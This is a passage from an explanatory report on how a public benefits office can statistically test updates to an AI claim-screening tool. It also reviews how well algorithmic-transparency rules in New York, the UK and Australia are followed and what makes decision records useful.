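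A paired comparison takes far less work. The office runs the same 200 errors through both versions and looks only at the claims where they disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose the new version misses six errors that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed. Its rate is 77 percent, as before, but the chance of all six disagreements going against it by luck is only 1 in 64. Now suppose it misses 20 that the old version caught and catches 14 that the old one missed. Its rate is again 77 percent, but a split at least that unfavourable would occur by chance about one time in five.

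The office can also open the six claims and look for a common cause. If they all contain scanned payslips, the update has probably damaged the part of the tool that reads scans, and the supplier has a specific fault to repair. The office can only do this kind of test while it has access to both versions, which is the main reason to pay for parallel running.

False alarms are easier to test, because the office has 9,800 sound claims from the same month. At a threshold of 85, the old version wrongly flagged 190 of them. Chance would typically change that count by about 14 in a fresh sample of the same size, so a rise to 250 would stand out.

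NIST recommends that organisations report accuracy with a realistic test set and details of the method. A test set of last year's claims becomes less realistic as claimants and jobs change, so the office has to replace some of the claims each year. It should also decide before the test how large a fall in accuracy would make it refuse the update, because a manager who wants a new feature may find reasons to overlook a poor result. The supplier shouldn't receive the test claims, because it could tune the tool to them.

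### Whether organisations follow disclosure rules

Some laws require organisations to publish part of this information. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. According to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, these employers must have the tool independently audited for bias, notify the public and applicants, and let applicants request an alternative method.

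In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. The companies may not be typical of the city, and the 17 instances are unproven, but the gap suggests that the department was missing much of what it could have found.

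The law's design made this likely. According to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants who don't know software has screened them have no reason to complain, and without complaints the department seldom learns which employers to examine. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

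A separate law, Local Law 35, requires an annual report on the algorithmic tools used by the city's own agencies. This report has a similar problem, because agencies choose what to report about themselves. A state audit covered by City & State (2026) examined this self-reporting. A city spokesperson said the March 2026 edition listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting better or simply that they have more tools.

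The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has produced more visible compliance. Public bodies fill in its template and publish the record to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* says each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed part for experts. The government published the first version of the standard in November 2021, and a 2022 trial produced six reports, according to OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation.

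In 2025 the standard became mandatory for central government departments and many of their public bodies. The article *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 published records by April 2026. It also reports that the government met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and any tools the departments had failed to identify. The increase from six records to 125 is progress, but it doesn't show what share of the tools in use have records.

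### When records change a decision

Critics of such duties argue that organisations fill in the form and carry on as before. Australia's experience gives this view some support. Since February 2025, its federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information.

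But information from suppliers has changed some decisions. Of the US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, one rejected a product and another restricted its drones. In both cities, somebody had the power to act on what the supplier disclosed or withheld. The drone supplier's answer was also specific enough to suggest what to do.

These few interview accounts suggest how to write a record that might make a difference, though they don't show how often records do. The benefits office should complete the record before the director decides, while the figures can still change the choice. The auditor should be able to send it back. The conditions for reopening the decision should be numbers that somebody checks every month, since a promise to "monitor performance" doesn't commit anyone to a specific action.

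It also helps if the writer expects an outsider to read the record, as the regulator's examiners routinely do in US banking. New guidance from the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, lists sixteen subjects for examiners to consider when a bank uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. They include documentation, performance monitoring and vendor risk. The guidance suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences. The benefits office's auditor could do a similar check in an afternoon by comparing the 24 minutes in the record with the review times in the log.

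People are more likely to read full records if there are few of them. If each takes two working days, recording all eight of the office's main choices would take 16 days, much of it spent on matters such as how the screen looks. The office could instead spend six days writing full records for the threshold, the reviewing hours and the claims it pays unseen. For the other five, a dated line with the setting, the reason and the name of the person who chose it is usually enough.
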